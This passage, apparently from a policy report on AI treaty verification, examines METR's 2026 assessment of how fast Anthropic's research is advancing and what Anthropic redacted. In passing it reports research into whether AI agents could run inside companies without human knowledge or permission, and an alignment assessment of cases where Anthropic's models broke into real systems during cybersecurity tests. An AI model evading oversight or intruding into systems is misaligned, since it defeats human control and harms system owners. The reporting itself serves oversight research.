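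International inspectorates do, however, rely on personal secrecy duties. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each OPCW staff member signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave. The OPCW's head can discipline those who break it and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. The inspectors work for the organization, not for a rival government, and a country can refuse individual inspectors in advance, which a developer facing the Commission can't do.

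An AI treaty could copy these arrangements, but they would not stop a government from secretly recruiting an inspector. Five years of silence would probably outlast the commercial value of many training methods, because AI changes quickly. Neutral staff would also be hard to recruit, because developers compete for the same people.

Nuclear and chemical plants can cover equipment or keep sensitive records on site, so inspections there don't rely on secrecy duties alone. For AI, secrecy duties make most sense for job records and other evidence that people have to read. They protect weights poorly, because punishing the person who took a copy doesn't get it back.

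## METR's access to Anthropic and what was redacted

In the summer and fall of 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, studied how fast Anthropic's research was advancing and how much AI was speeding it up. Anthropic faced the same problem as an operator inspected under a treaty, although METR wasn't enforcing one, because the records METR could use to answer its questions could also help a competitor.

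### What METR saw

METR's team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so the study took roughly half a person-year, including about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

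Anthropic gave METR data on most of the process of building a model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Anthropic supplied measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the amount of computing used for each, and test scores for internal models. It also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

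*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out the rules for publication. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

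### What METR could publish

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

METR was free to share these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. As Bot Mutiny summarizes it, METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Here they are alongside evidence that METR discussed openly:

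| Evidence METR saw | What readers got |
|---|---|
| Test scores, including those of unreleased models | The rate of improvement, with a margin of error |
| Interviews and informal staff polls | Some remarks, and the staff's average guess that AI made them 12 times faster at their own work |
| Amount of computing used in training | The conclusion that faster growth in computing doesn't explain the speed-up |
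| Private version of Anthropic's August risk report | A comparison with the public version |
| Key intermediate measures | A general description |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | A general description |
| Details of possible bottlenecks | The conclusion that METR saw none that would prevent further acceleration |
| Forecasts for future models | A general description |

Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

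The test scores are the main evidence that outsiders can examine. METR used a combined score from many tests and found that it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

### When the evidence is the trade secret

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. According to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

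This is a plausible reason for withholding estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that let a developer reach the same ability with less computing. Suppose Anthropic needed 10^26 operations to reach a certain level of ability last year and needs only half as many now. A rival who learned this would know that a twofold saving was possible and, if the figures were broken down by stage of training, where to look for it.

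A treaty body would want the same estimate. If methods become twice as efficient in a year, a cap of 10^26 operations allows a model that would previously have needed 2 × 10^26, so the treaty body may have to lower the cap. To decide on a new one, it would ask developers for one of the things Anthropic redacted.

An inspector checking a cap on training runs can often avoid seeing proprietary information, for instance by asking only whether utilization was below a threshold. METR had no similar option, because the most direct evidence of how fast Anthropic's research was advancing was a proprietary record of which parts had improved and by how much.

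Anthropic did let METR publish the answer, "about twice as fast." This resembles the green or red light on a warhead detector, except that the two sides would have tested the detector beforehand and agreed on what it measures. There is no agreed way to measure research progress. METR's staff were not unanimous, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence.

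The public evidence would be a poor basis for enforcement. Suppose an agreement forbade developers to improve their models at more than 1.5 times their historical rate. The main estimate of 1.9 would be evidence of a violation, but an accused developer could cite the analyses that gave 1.1, or METR's estimate of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Accusers would need the redacted evidence to respond, and other governments would have to rely on METR's account of it.

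Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI and can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. Inspectors can keep a uranium measurement secret because everyone accepts the method, but experts who disagree about the method need to see one another's data.

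Outsiders have used METR's conclusions despite the redactions. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers whether AI progress could keep accelerating once AI does all the research, and counts METR's claim of "no foreseeable bottlenecks" as evidence that it could. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. Davidson treats the claim as one piece of evidence among several, which seems reasonable, but neither he nor his readers can check it.

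### Why other reports lost less

METR has examined Anthropic several times under different terms. Four of these projects allow a comparison:

| Project in 2026 | What METR saw | What the companies could do | What they redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March exercise at four companies | Their most capable internal models; private information about their use and monitoring | Redact their own information or withdraw, but not block the public report | Little that METR considered important |
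| October review of risks from misaligned models | The internal version of Anthropic's risk report | Block the review or redact any part | Nothing |
| November assessment of research speed | Internal data and interviews | Redact anything non-public | Most of the best evidence |
| November review of risks from automated research | The private risk report and the same internal data | Redact anything non-public | Some evidence; METR described every redaction that mattered |

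Anthropic had the most power over the October review and removed nothing, so the contract alone can't explain the difference in redactions. The questions METR asked seem to have mattered more.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR could test the models itself and read their unedited reasoning. The results show what a model might do, and bad results would embarrass the companies, but they contain much less about how to build a better model. The companies also shared trends in their pace of progress, but the main conclusions depended less on these.

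METR's leniency may account for part of the difference. It mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so readers have to rely on its judgment that the others were less important. METR acknowledges that the companies removed a number of interesting details and that it objected to relatively few redactions. Any company could also have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information.

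The October result is also less reassuring than it looks, because reviewers who see less of a company's private information are less likely to write something the company wants removed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced five days before the review appeared.

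The public and private versions of the August risk report differed on the question METR was studying. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

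Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider who had read only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect that the threshold had been crossed. Comparing a company's private records with its public claims is useful even if the inspector can't publish the records, as long as they can report a mismatch.

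METR has not always examined Anthropic's choices about what to withhold. An earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, relied heavily on private tests and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not consider whether Anthropic was right to exclude that material. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) went further. It drew on an unredacted version of the report and described the redactions made for the public version.

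### Seeing and telling

An agreement on inspections has to limit both what inspectors may see and what they may disclose. At a chemical plant, a cover over a machine limits what inspectors see, and a request from managers to remove business secrets from the draft report limits what they disclose. Anthropic gave METR generous access but set strict limits on what it could disclose.

Both limits can change during an inspection. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic ended the check before METR had reached a conclusion, and METR disclosed this. Chemical weapons inspectors who can't see enough may record an "uncertainty" that every member state can read. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, so that an operator couldn't quietly cancel a check that was going badly.

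An operator with the right to redact the finished report can also see which evidence supports an unwelcome conclusion before deciding what is secret. Anthropic left METR's main conclusions intact, even those in tension with its own public report, but another operator might not. The two sides could reduce this risk by agreeing, before the inspectors arrive, which categories of information count as secret.

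Giving an outsider wide access to records can expose gaps in a company's own account, even if the records are never published. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while collecting material for METR, it noticed that it had missed a set of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

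METR's access to Anthropic also creates new places from which secrets can leak. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public AI models, and in May others tried and failed to reach its internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers in both cases obtained nothing sensitive. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, under an arrangement Anthropic announced in October, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. That may help keep files off METR's own computers.

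Using company equipment doesn't limit what people remember or where they work next. One member of the METR team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The episode shows that an inspected company can easily become an inspector's next employer, even when nobody intends to buy influence.

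Some evidence could go to a limited group instead of the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what Anthropic can share with evaluators but not with everyone. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A second group of experts with the same access could report whether it agreed with METR, without publishing the data. That would reduce dependence on METR's judgment, but more people would know the confidential information.

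### A friendly inspector

METR doesn't compete with Anthropic, so Anthropic could show it a figure and still keep that figure from rivals. If an inspector came from a rival state that wanted the information for its own developers, showing it to the inspector would be the same as giving it to a rival. Anthropic would have to make its redactions before the visit, and the inspector would lose the evidence that METR found most useful. Inspectors from a neutral organization might see more, but only if the developer trusted them not to pass it on.

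The access was also voluntary, whereas EU law allows the European Commission to demand access. METR recognizes that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. In the spring exercise, it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little to do with its main assessment. A treaty inspector with a legal right to enter would have less need to stay on good terms with the host. But a developer that was breaking the rules would have had no reason to invite METR in, so Anthropic's cooperation is weak evidence of how such a developer would behave.

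METR relied on data and interviews that Anthropic provided to judge how fast research was moving. An inspector checking a training run against a treaty limit would have an easier task in one respect, because the number of operations the hardware performed doesn't depend on how experts interpret test scores. But the inspector could not rely on the operator's figures alone.
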